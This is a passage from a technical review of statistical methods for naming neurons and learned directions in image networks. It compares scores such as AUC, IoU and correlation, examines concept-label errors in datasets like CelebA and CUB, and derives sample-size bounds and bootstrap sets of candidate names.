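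The correction hardly matters for the strongest names. Neuron 88's AUC of 0.96 is nearly 20 standard deviations above 0.5, which no search over a few thousand formulas would reach by luck. The more serious limitation is that even a valid p-value only shows that positives and negatives differ in their projections. With enough images, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If half of the 50,000 images contained a concept, an AUC of 0.506 would be significant at the 0.05 level.

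Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, avoid the selection problem by testing each name on new images. They named 64 units of a scene classifier by comparing the labelled objects in images with high and low activations, then searched Google Images for each name. They confirmed a name if at least 80 percent of one set of these images activated the unit, which left 32 names. They then ran a Mann-Whitney test for each confirmed name on the remaining images, using images found for other names as negatives, and 29 passed at the 0.05 level.

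Here are three of the 29, with the share of test images that activated the unit:

| Unit | Name | Images found for the name | Images found for other names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | crosswalk | 95% | 23% | below 0.00001 |
| 43 | skyscraper | 100% | 67% | below 0.00001 |
| 23 | fence | 100% | 79% | 0.0006 |

"Crosswalk" is a plausible name for what activates unit 47. Unit 43 is active on two thirds of the images found for other names, yet its p-value is in the same range as unit 47's. Some of those images may contain skyscrapers, since "city" was one of the other names, but that can't explain most of them. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) describes an earlier version of this check, in which a unit named "cross walk" was active on 89 percent of the images found for its name and 29 percent of the others. Reporting both shares, as the two studies do, is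 more informative than reporting the p-value alone.

### Making positives for a missing concept

INVERT needs labelled examples of a concept, but researchers can sometimes make them. INVERT first named neuron 154 of ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that some neurons respond to Chinese watermarks, which ImageNet doesn't label, so they printed random Chinese text on 50 images and Latin text on 50 others. After they added these 100 images, INVERT renamed the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

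Image generators make it possible to test almost any name this way. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a proposed name and computes an AUC for how well the unit's activations rank them above ordinary photos. In a first test, on output neurons of four classifiers, the true class names had a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images therefore seem to work as positive examples, at least for ordinary objects.

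Kopf and colleagues then compared naming methods on hidden units of six networks. INVERT had the highest mean AUC, or tied for it, in five of them, but they warn that the comparison may favor INVERT because it also chooses its names by AUC. In the sixth network, INVERT reached only 0.73, while CLIP-Dissect, which uses the image-text model CLIP to match a unit's activations to words, reached 0.95. A third method, MILAN, scored close to chance, partly because it produces names such as "white areas" that an image generator can't draw well. A low score can therefore result from a bad name or from poor generated images.

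The scores also depend on the set-up. For the same layer of ResNet50, Kopf and colleagues report 0.96 for INVERT and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, while Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, report 0.88 and 0.87, and 0.97 for their own method. In LINE, a language model proposes a name, an image generator produces five images of it, and the language model receives the unit's activations on those images before proposing another name. Zaigrajew and colleagues use mean activation to search for names and AUC only to evaluate the final ones, because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't distinguish good names from better ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a threshold again, measuring how many of the generated images activate a unit more strongly than the cut-off for its top 1 percent of activations.

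### Choosing harder negatives

A name that is too narrow can still have a high AUC, and generated negatives can help with this. Suppose a unit responds in the same way to 100 dog breeds, out of 1,000 equally common classes, and to nothing else. The name "golden retriever" has an AUC of 0.95 against all the other classes, although it covers only a hundredth of what the unit detects. Its AUC drops to 0.5 if the negatives are all other dog breeds.

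The method in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) takes 36 similar images from the 50 that activate a unit most and asks GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, what they have in common. A second language model lists five sibling concepts from the same broader category as GPT-4V's answer. It then writes pairs of captions, one for an image containing the concept and one for an image containing only a sibling. An image generator turns the captions into 50 positive and 50 negative images, and the score is the share of pairs in which the positive image activates the unit more.

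For one unit of a CLIP network, the proposed name was "nfl team merchandise", and the siblings included tennis merchandise. The score was 0.984, so the unit does not respond equally to all sports merchandise. The selection problem is also smaller here, because the score comes from new images and tests only one name. But the test depends on which siblings the language model lists. Hoang and colleagues report that the model sometimes chose too broad a category or a sibling that overlapped with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines".

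The main comparison used the first 100 output neurons of a ResNet50. The method interpreted 99 of them, compared with 11 for FALCON, an earlier method that takes its words from image captions. The count includes neurons matched to a broader or related concept, so it is not an accuracy of 99 percent. The method gave the neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads the same name, "sharks", and named the neuron for tench, a kind of fish, "people holding fish". Sibling negatives do little to prevent names that are too broad, because images of sharks in general may well activate a hammerhead neuron more than images of rays do.

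Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, use hard negatives earlier, when choosing the name. For each of a unit's 30 most active images x⁺, they find the most similar image x⁻ on which the unit's activation is below its average. CLIP turns both into vectors φ of length 1, and the method removes what they share:

$$v = \varphi(x^+) - \gamma\, \big(\varphi(x^+) \cdot \varphi(x^-)\big)\, \varphi(x^-)$$

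With γ = 1, the result is perpendicular to the vector of the similar image, while a smaller γ removes less. The method adds up the results, weighted by activation, and picks the name whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the sum. AUC is used only afterwards, to test the name on generated images against 500 random photos.

One sparse autoencoder latent shows the benefit of the new method. Nearly all of the latent's top images contained spiders, though one of the top five showed a web with no spider. Other methods named the latent "spider" or "garden spider", while the new method chose "spider web". Generated pictures of webs activated the latent strongly, but pictures generated for the other names did not.

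The method can also remove too much. For a latent that responds to elephants, the similar images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed much of the information about animals, and the name became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 brought back "African elephant".

Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of two image classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. With names from a fixed list, the mean AUC was 0.87 for their method, 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.81 for SemanticLens, the method they extended. Linear Explanations, which models a unit's whole range of activations, also scored 0.87. When a vision-language model added candidate names after seeing both sets of images, the new method reached 0.90 and Linear Explanations 0.88. The gains were larger for mean activation on the generated images, which was on average 14 percent higher than with SemanticLens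 and 6 percent higher than with CLIP-Dissect. The random negatives probably explain part of why the AUC gains were smaller. Few of the 500 photos would contain either a spider or a web, so an AUC measured against them depends little on whether a method can tell the two apart.

The researchers could not use AUC in their medical test, on a network that detects skin cancer, because they had no generator for such images. Instead, they measured how well the activations of 64 latents correlated with another model's estimate of how closely each image matched the name. When names came from the eight diagnoses in the dataset, the subtraction worked poorly at full strength. Its mean correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP represented the similar images almost identically to the active ones, so subtracting them removed useful information too. With γ = 0.5 and candidate names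 that a language model wrote after seeing both sets of images, the correlation rose to 0.25, the highest of any method.

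## Comparing scores when labels are missing or wrong

Unit 205 of a scene classifier gets the name "car" under IoU and "ocean" under AUC, and we can't tell which name is better without knowing what the unit detects. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores in cases where the right answer is clearer. They deliberately worsened a concept's labels to see whether each score fell, and they tested the scores on neurons whose meaning was known. Real concept labels also contain accidental errors, which make some of the scores that did best in this comparison much less reliable.

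### Translating the terms

Because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, several familiar names refer to different scores in their paper:

| Name here | Name in their paper |
|---|---|
| Precision | Recall |
| Recall | Precision |
| AUC (as in INVERT) | Inverse AUC |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC |

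Their "AUC", "balanced accuracy" and "AUPRC" swap the roles of detector and label, so they appear below as "reversed" scores. When labels are yes-or-no and the detector fires rarely, reversed average precision is almost exactly precision times recall. F1, IoU and accuracy are the same in both conventions.

The comparison also includes the Pearson correlation between the projections and the labels, counting a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0. It equals

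$$r = \frac{\bar z_+ - \bar z_-}{\sigma_z}\,\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where z̄₊ and z̄₋ are the mean projections of the positives and negatives, σ_z is the standard deviation of all projections, and π is the share of samples that are positive. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the means. Here it compares a list of projections with a list of labels, unlike the cosine used earlier to match a direction with a probe.

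### Halving and doubling the labels

For the first test, Oikarinen and colleagues took each neuron's correct concept and deleted each of its positive labels with probability one half, which made the concept too narrow. They then restored the labels and relabeled random negatives as positive until the number of positives had about doubled, which made the concept too broad. A good score should fall both times. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls greater than 0.001.

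They ran the test in eight settings, which included output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, output neurons of two language models, and concept detectors for bird photos. These are the average shares of neurons for which the score fell:

| Score | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Reversed average precision | 95.6% | 99.5% |
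| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference of mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Reversed AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Deleting positive labels at random leaves recall the same on average, so recall falls about half the time. Adding positive labels can only raise precision or leave it unchanged.

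Oikarinen and colleagues also ran both tests on simulated detectors that match their concept perfectly, for concepts present in as many as half of the samples or as few as one in 10,000. A score passes if it falls more than 90 percent of the time in each of the four tests. Correlation, cosine, reversed average precision, F1 and IoU pass. Average precision narrowly fails because it falls only 89.5 percent of the time in the simulated doubling test. Its failures come from concepts present in half of the samples, where doubling makes nearly every sample positive and average precision stays close to 1 regardless of the detector's output.

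Correlation passes only if the samples are representative. To save money, some studies measure it on a mixture of the most active samples and random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60 percent of neurons when the number of labels doubled. The added labels are spread over the whole dataset, so few of them appear among 25 random samples.

### Rare concepts and narrow names

Most failures occur because the concepts are rare. In the simulated doubling test, when a concept is present in a tenth of the samples, every score in the table except precision falls every time. As concepts become rarer, the changes in most of the failing scores shrink towards zero.

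Take a perfect detector and delete half of its concept's positives. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation falls to about 0.71, however rare the concept is. AUC becomes

$$AUC = 1 - \frac{\pi}{4 - 2\pi}$$

where π is the concept's original share of the samples. For an ImageNet class, with π = 0.001, AUC falls from 1 to 0.99975. The remaining positives still rank at the top, and the deleted ones are too few among the negatives to matter. In the bird dataset, where every concept tested is present in at least 5 percent of images, AUC fell for every detector. For the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, it fell for only 21 percent. When Oikarinen and colleagues counted falls as small as 0.0001, that share rose to 78 percent, so AUC usually does move in the right direction, but by very little.

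INVERT favors narrow classes for the same reason, which is that AUC averages over the parts of a concept. A random half of a concept's positives has about the same AUC as the full set, so which of the two scores higher is random.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked this with real subclasses. They took neurons for 400 broad ImageNet categories and replaced each category with its largest subclass. Correlation fell for all the neurons and IoU fell for 92 percent, but AUC fell for only 54 percent.

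### Neurons of known meaning

The second test asks whether a score ranks correct names above wrong ones. In each of ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and sorted all the pairs by score. They then computed average precision over the sorted list, which is 1 if every correct pair comes before every wrong one. The means over the ten settings were:

| Score under test | Result |
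|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 0.867 |
| Reversed average precision | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.757 |
| Average precision | 0.690 |
| Precision | 0.672 |

Precision failed worst when the list contained concepts of different breadth. It scored 0.999 when the list had only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but 0.083 after broader categories and neurons for them were added. This is because a neuron that fires only on one breed of dog also has perfect precision for "dog" and "animal". On the longer list, IoU scored 0.876 and correlation scored 0.940.

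AUC sometimes beats IoU. For the concept neurons of a network trained on birds, AUC reached 0.896 and IoU 0.639. AUC's main weakness is with rare concepts, and the bird concepts are common. AUC also doesn't use a threshold, so a badly placed one can't affect it.

This test is somewhat stricter than naming requires. All the neurons share one sorted list, so a score does badly if its values aren't comparable between neurons, even if it picks the right concept for each. Comparable values matter for choosing a common cut-off, but not for finding the best name for one direction.

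The test was also easier than naming directions because Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the firing threshold for each score on a random 5 percent of the neurons, whose meanings they knew. A researcher with only unnamed directions has no such neurons to tune on. The team also warns that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. The label tests included hidden neurons but treated the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which favors IoU.

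Cosine changes when a constant is added to every activation, a flaw that neither test detects. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird network's concept neurons lowered cosine's result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the others unchanged. Such a shift is harmless because the next layer can subtract it. Projections onto a learned direction can have any mean, so correlation is a safer choice than cosine.

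### When the missing labels are a mistake

The halving test assumes that the remaining labels describe a narrower concept, so the score should fall. But if annotators overlooked half of the cars, the concept is still "car" and a lower score is misleading. AUC's insensitivity to missing positives is then an advantage. Labels can also be missing in tests with generated images, because some of the ordinary photos used as negatives may show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues consider AUC suitable for such tests, though not as the only evidence for a name.

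In the worked example at the start, the detector fired on 500 patches and was named "car", which had an IoU of 0.57, compared with 0.32 for "vehicle". Suppose annotators missed half of the 600 cars at random, while the labels for "vehicle" are complete. The true positives fall from 400 to 200 and the false negatives from 200 to 100. The detector still fires on 500 patches, so 300 of them count as false positives. The IoU for "car" drops to 200/600 = 0.33, which is still just above the score for "vehicle". If 60 percent of the car labels are missing, it drops to 160/580 = 0.28, and the name changes to "vehicle".

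If a share p of the positive labels is missing at random, the expected counts give

$$IoU_p = \frac{(1-p)\,TP}{TP + FP + (1-p)\,FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN are the counts with complete labels. "Vehicle" overtakes "car" when p reaches about 0.53. If an audit has estimated p, the same formula can undo the damage. With TP′, FP′ and FN′ for the counts from the incomplete labels,

$$IoU = \frac{TP'}{(1-p)(TP' + FP') + FN'}$$

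With 60 percent missing, this gives 160/(0.4·500 + 80) = 0.57, the original value.

Missing labels lower the scores of good detectors the most. When half the labels are missing, a perfect detector's score drops from 1 to 0.5. The score of a detector with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.20, the averages for Doumanoglou and colleagues' constrained variant on ResNet18, drops only from 0.19 to 0.15. Missing labels therefore also narrow the gap between the scores of good and mediocre detectors.

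Wrong positive labels lower both IoU and AUC. If 2 percent of the 9,400 patches without a car are labeled "car", the concept gains 188 false examples and its IoU falls from 0.57 to 0.45. An AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.84, because the false examples have projections like those of ordinary negatives.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula fails if annotators miss some kinds of cars more often than others. Small, distant cars are hard for people to spot and may also be hard for the detector. Suppose the 300 missing labels include all 200 cars that the detector misses. The IoU then rises to 300/500 = 0.60, higher than with complete labels. If all 300 belong to cars that the detector finds, the IoU falls to 100/700 = 0.14, which can be low enough for the detector to lose its name.

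The bird dataset CUB contains errors of this kind. It has 11,788 photos of 200 species, and each photo's attributes were labelled by a single crowdworker. To reduce the noise, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have the label "black wings", every crow gets it. The vote removes many random errors, but it also labels wings that aren't visible in the photo and erases differences between males and females.

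Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species labels and the photo labels agree on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Agreement was only about 84 percent among the labels that annotators were most certain about, so careless guesses cannot explain most of the mismatch. The photo labels are also flawed, since some annotators marked tail attributes on birds when only the head was in view.

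When labels are assigned by species, a detector that recognizes crows can score better on "black wings" than one that responds to black wings, because the second doesn't respond to crows whose wings are hidden, and those images are still labeled "black wings". Saralajew and colleagues saw something similar in networks they trained on these labels. The networks used the bird's head to predict attributes of its body, wings and tail, even when each concept score came from a small patch of the image.

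### Error rates in concept datasets

The most detailed figures come from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photos, each labeled for 40 attributes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label the same 1,000 faces. They disagreed on 3 faces for "eyeglasses" and on 512 for "high cheekbones". The second figure is about what guessing would produce, so it makes little sense to speak of a correct label for an attribute like that.

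The researchers then audited the 12 attributes on which the two people had agreed at least 95 percent of the time. For each, they checked at least 500 positive and 500 negative labels from the dataset. The last two columns below are calculated from their error rates and from how common each label is among some 10,000 duplicate photos in the same study:

| Attribute | Positives that are wrong | Negatives that are wrong | All labels that are wrong | IoU of a perfect detector |
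|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.2% | 0.18% | 2.0% | 0.96 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 11.5% | 0.81 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.41% | 1.7% | 0.50 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 0.96% | 4.6% | 0.37 |

If a share π of samples carries the label, and shares e₊ and e₋ of the positive and negative labels are wrong, a perfect detector gets

$$IoU_{\max} = \frac{\pi(1 - e_+)}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e_-}$$

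The overall accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to this limit. The labels for "bald" are more than 98 percent accurate, yet a perfect detector of baldness would score only 0.50, because few people are bald and nearly half of those labeled bald are not. "Mouth slightly open" has almost seven times as many wrong labels but a much higher limit.

For naming, differences in label error between attributes matter more than the average error rate. If every label were equally unreliable, all the scores would fall, but the best concept would often still score highest. With limits as different as 0.37 and 0.96, a single cut-off could reject a perfect detector of goatees and accept a mediocre detector of "male".

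Broden, the source of most of the names in the earlier sections, has been checked less. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a version that other researchers had repackaged as image crops. They used SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, to separate each concept's positives from its negatives, then examined the concepts with the worst results. They found wrong labels, rather than the gaps in SigLIP's recognition they had expected, and dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, including "eye", "mouth", "clock" and "street". Some of the errors may come from the repackaging and not from Broden itself. A search that starts from the worst results could also miss concepts with fewer errors.

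### Effects on names and concept vectors

The known-neuron test directly measures how much the source of the labels matters. In two of the ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues used the same neurons, images and concepts, including the broader categories, but took the labels from ImageNet in one and from SigLIP in the other. With SigLIP's labels, the result fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for correlation, from 0.88 to 0.70 for IoU and from 0.81 to 0.54 for AUC. Changing the labels affected the result more than switching between correlation and IoU. AUC fell the most, so its resistance to randomly missing positives did not extend to the errors of a real labelling model.

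Wrong labels also damage the probes that serve as named references for other directions. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied networks that first predict a list of concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class. They flipped 40 percent of the concept labels in CUB at random before training, and average concept accuracy fell from 96.5 to 85.4 percent. Most of the drop came from about 23 percent of the concepts, whose accuracy fell to 40 percent, while the rest stayed near 99 percent.

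Random label flips are particularly harmful to rare concepts. If 5 percent of samples contain a concept, flipping 40 percent of all labels leaves about 13 incorrect positive labels for every correct one. Naming a direction after its nearest probe would then favor common and well-labelled concepts, regardless of what the direction detects.

Changing the training method can reduce the effect of wrong labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped 10 to 40 percent of training labels and found that a loss based on preferences between sets of concepts generally preserved concept AUC better than the usual loss. When *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 text datasets, probes on 128 sparse autoencoder latents did no better, on average, than ordinary probes on the raw activations.

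### Repairing the labels

Checking every label is impractical for most datasets, so repair methods select the ones most likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues cleaned part of CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels by hand and trained several classifiers on random subsets of the cleaned data. They ran the classifiers on the remaining images and grouped these by how much the classifiers agreed. Where agreement was high, they audited a sample and accepted the group if the sample had few errors. They labelled small groups with low agreement by hand and put large ones through another round. People checked 30 percent of the images in total. They also added a third label for faces whose mouth was hidden, for example by a microphone. The bird labels need the same option, since a hidden wing should count neither for nor against a detector of black wings.

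Other methods flag individual labels. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) trained a classifier on five CelebA attributes and ranked the images by how strongly its predictions contradicted their labels. The 100 top-ranked images contained errors about 4.5 times as often as random ones. An estimated 15 percent of the images had an error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) needs no clean labels and works even when the model has memorized the wrong ones. It uses the direction in which each example would push the model's weights. Over 22 noisy settings, it separated wrong from right labels with a mean AUC of 0.949, while other scores that used only the final model reached 0.73 to 0.89.

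Using the detector under test to choose which labels to check is riskier. Rechecking only the samples where the detector and the labels disagree can never lower the detector's IoU. A false positive that turns out to contain the concept becomes a true positive, and a false negative that turns out not to contain it drops out of the calculation. Both changes raise the score. The label errors whose correction would lower it are in samples where the detector and the label agree, which are not rechecked.

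In the car example, a researcher could recheck all 300 disagreements and a random sample of the 400 true positives and 9,300 true negatives. If a sample of 200 true negatives contained two overlooked cars, the full 9,300 would contain about 93. Counting these as false negatives would lower the IoU from 0.57 to 0.50. The runner-up concepts need the same checks, or the comparison will unfairly favor the concept that first scored highest.

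Random checks are inefficient for rare concepts because most sampled images don't contain the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activation to predict which images would affect the correlation most, and showed raters more of those. They corrected for the uneven selection by weighting each image by the inverse of its chance of being selected. This matched the accuracy of random selection with about a thirtieth of the labels.

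The raters make mistakes too. In the same study, crowdworkers gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept and one rater checks each image. At that error rate, raters would correctly mark 87 of the 100 and wrongly mark 1,287 of the others. A majority vote among three raters would still produce about 460 false positives and only 95 true ones.

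The researchers' remedy is to start from how rare the concept is and update on each vote with Bayes' rule. If raters err independently at a rate η, then

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes}-\text{no}}$$

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, two votes for "yes" and one for "no" give a 6 percent chance that the concept is present, while three votes for "yes" give a 75 percent chance. Using these probabilities as labels cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a further factor of about five. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it doesn't help when most of them mistake the same van for a car.

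A vision-language model can relabel a dataset for less than 1 percent of the cost of human labels, according to *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024). On CelebA, the model's labels matched the originals 79.5 percent of the time. When people labelled the images again, they agreed more often with the model's labels on 20 attributes and more often with the original labels on the other 20. Replacing all the labels would therefore improve them for some concepts and worsen them for others, so a researcher would need to check each concept before choosing which set of labels to use.

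## Sample size and the length of the concept list

Even when every label is correct, a direction can get the wrong name if the researcher scores the concepts on too few samples. Yan and colleagues describe naming as roughly machine learning in reverse, and they use this comparison to work out how many samples are enough. Just as a network often does worse on new data than on its training data, a name can fit a direction worse on new samples than on the samples used to choose it.

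### Why the best score is too high

A concept's measured score differs by a random error from its true score, which is the score that an unlimited supply of similar samples would give. This error usually averages about zero for a concept chosen in advance, but above zero for the highest-scoring concept, because a positive error makes a concept more likely to come first.

Suppose a direction has nothing to do with any concept on the list, and each concept has 10 positives among 10,000 images. Every true AUC is then 0.5. If the errors are independent, the highest measured AUC will average about 0.64 with 10 concepts, 0.73 with 100 and 0.79 with 1,197, the number in Broden. On new images, the winner's AUC would average 0.5 again. (INVERT's p-values look too good for the same reason.)

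A cut-off also favors names that scored well by chance. Of the 32 names that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed with their 80 percent cut-off, 5 fell below it on the remaining images, and "bedroom, duvet" reached only 65 percent. Each name had only about 20 remaining images, so chance could also explain some of these drops.

### A bound on the error

Yan and colleagues limit the damage in three steps, which are easiest to follow for accuracy. For n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured accuracy is off by r or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nr²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for r gives

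$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), r is 0.014. This covers one concept chosen in advance.

The second step extends the result to the whole list. The probability that at least one of |C| scores is off by r or more is at most |C| times the limit for a single score. This is called the union bound, and it holds even if the concepts are related. To keep the total at δ, each concept may use only δ/|C|, so

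$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,197 concepts, r rises to 0.023. With 95 percent confidence, every measured accuracy on the list is within 0.023 of its true value.

Finally, compare the chosen concept ĉ with the concept c* whose true score is highest. The true score of ĉ is at most r below its measured score. Its measured score is at least as high as that of c*, which is at most r below the true score of c*. Therefore

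$$s(\hat c) \ge s(c^*) - 2r$$

where s is the true score. The chosen name is at most 0.046 less accurate than the best name on the list. It need not be the best name, and the best name need not be good.

A held-out split makes the second step unnecessary for the reported score, because the researcher scores only the chosen concept on it. With 5,000 held-out samples, the error is at most 0.019. This score is unbiased, but it doesn't show whether another concept would have scored higher.

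### Different scores need different numbers of samples

For other scores, the formula stays the same but n shrinks to an effective sample size. Precision is the accuracy on the samples where the detector fires, so n counts only those samples. IoU is the accuracy on the samples where the detector fires or the concept is present.

*A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, gives a different argument for AUC. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative samples, replacing one positive can change the AUC by at most 1/n₊, and replacing one negative by at most 1/n₋. If positives are rare, a single one can therefore change the result a lot. The effective sample size is π(1 − π)n, where n is the total number of samples and π is the share that are positive. AUC therefore needs 4 times as many samples as accuracy when half of them are positive, 21 times as many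 at 5 percent, and about 1,000 times as many at 0.1 percent.

These are the errors for 1,197 concepts, 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence. The counts for IoU, precision and recall are those for "car" in the worked example at the start:

| Score | Effective sample size | Case | Error r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | n | any concept | 0.023 |
| AUC | π(1 − π)n | concept in 5% of samples | 0.11 |
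| AUC | π(1 − π)n | concept in 0.1% of samples | 0.73 |
| IoU | TP + FP + FN | 700 samples | 0.09 |
| Precision | TP + FP | 500 samples | 0.10 |
| Recall | TP + FN | 600 samples | 0.09 |

An error of 0.73 makes the guarantee useless, since even a measured AUC of 1 would be compatible with a true AUC of 0.27. For rare concepts, the number of positives matters far more than the total number of samples. Broden has an average of 38 images per scene, so the AUC error is 0.38 no matter how many other images the dataset contains. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 540 positives per concept.

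The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is often much smaller. Yan and colleagues measured the error for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1 percent of the images. As the number of samples grew, AUC did significantly better there than in their simulated data. They suggest this is because output neurons separate their own class from the others especially well. Hidden units may not separate concepts as well.

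### Fast convergence does not make a good score

Accuracy has the smallest error in the table, but it also differs least between good and bad names. In the worked example, "car" scored only 0.007 higher than "wheel" on accuracy, less than the 0.046 needed to be sure of the order. On IoU, "car" scored 0.25 higher than "vehicle", which exceeds the two scores' combined error of 0.15. The same 10,000 samples are therefore enough to rank the top two concepts by IoU, even though each IoU score has a larger error.

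The problem is worse for rare concepts. In one of their simulations, Yan and colleagues used a concept present in 0.1 percent of samples and a detector that fires on 5 percent of all samples, including 90 percent of those with the concept. The detector's accuracy for this concept is 0.9508, and for an equally rare but unrelated concept it would be 0.9491. A researcher would need more than seven million samples to guarantee the right order of two scores this close on a list of 1,197 concepts.

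In 1,000 random datasets of each size, accuracy converged fastest for this concept, and AUC and recall converged much more slowly than precision and IoU. But the true precision and IoU are both only 0.018, so a small absolute error can be large relative to the score. For a more common concept, present in 5 percent of samples, AUC converged faster than IoU, precision and recall, which converged at similar rates.

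A second simulation tested the whole procedure with 1,000 concepts, each present in 0.01 to 10 percent of samples. The researchers chose the concept with the highest measured score and recorded how far its true score fell below the highest true score. The 95th percentile of this shortfall decreased roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Accuracy again had the smallest shortfall, but this is only a weak reason to use it for naming, because good and bad names have such similar accuracy.

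### Longer lists

Adding concepts to the list raises the error only slowly, because |C| appears inside a logarithm. Going from 1,197 concepts to 20,000 raises the accuracy error from 0.023 to 0.026. Even the 12 billion three-concept formulas that Mu and Andreas considered would raise it only to 0.037. The bound has to include all of these formulas, even those that a beam search never tests, because the samples determine which ones the search tests.

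A long list is also likely to contain more near-synonyms, whose true scores may be too close to tell apart, and more rare concepts, whose AUCs are unreliable. If just one rare concept scores highest by chance, the direction will be named after it, even if a common concept fits better.

People also label less reliably when they have more concepts to check. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants marked which concepts from a list were present in photos. They found 72 percent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, 61 percent when it had 16 and 57 percent when it had 32.

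A short concept list may lack the right name for a unit, but whether a longer list does better depends on which concepts it adds. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) compared three lists for explaining units in a late layer of ResNet-50, scoring each by the correlation between a unit's real activations and those predicted from its explanation. The score was 0.338 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.377 with 8,438 concepts that combined class names, Broden labels and common nouns, and 0.356 with the 20,000 most common English words. The longest list may have scored lower than the combined list because it was noisier and lacked some of the precise class names.

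### Several names instead of one

When two concepts score almost the same, a different sample could reverse their order. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates collecting new data by resampling the data at hand. Their procedure returns a set of possible names:

1. Draw K new datasets from the probe dataset, each as large as the original. Draw with replacement, so that some samples appear several times and others not at all.
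2. Name the direction separately on each dataset.
3. Count how often each concept wins.
4. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent winner, until together they account for a chosen number of runs, such as 95 out of 100.

The paper also gives a guarantee that the set contains the right concept c*, assuming that c* is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by at least Δ. By the earlier argument, c* scores highest on a fresh dataset whenever every score is within Δ/2 of its true value. Let p be the upper limit that the bound gives for the probability that at least one score falls outside this range.

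Now suppose the K runs are independent and each picks c* with probability at least 1 − p. If the concepts in the set won k runs between them, c* can be missing only if it won at most K − k. This gives

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{K-k} \binom{K}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{K-i}$$

where S is the set. The paper prints different sums in its theorem and its proof, but this is the one that follows from the argument.

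The result is implausibly strong. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.5, the chance of missing c* would be less than one in 10²², even though each run is no more reliable than a coin toss. The error is in treating the runs as independent. They all resample the same probe dataset, so if that dataset happens to favor the wrong concept by a wide margin, nearly every run will repeat the mistake, and adding runs won't help.

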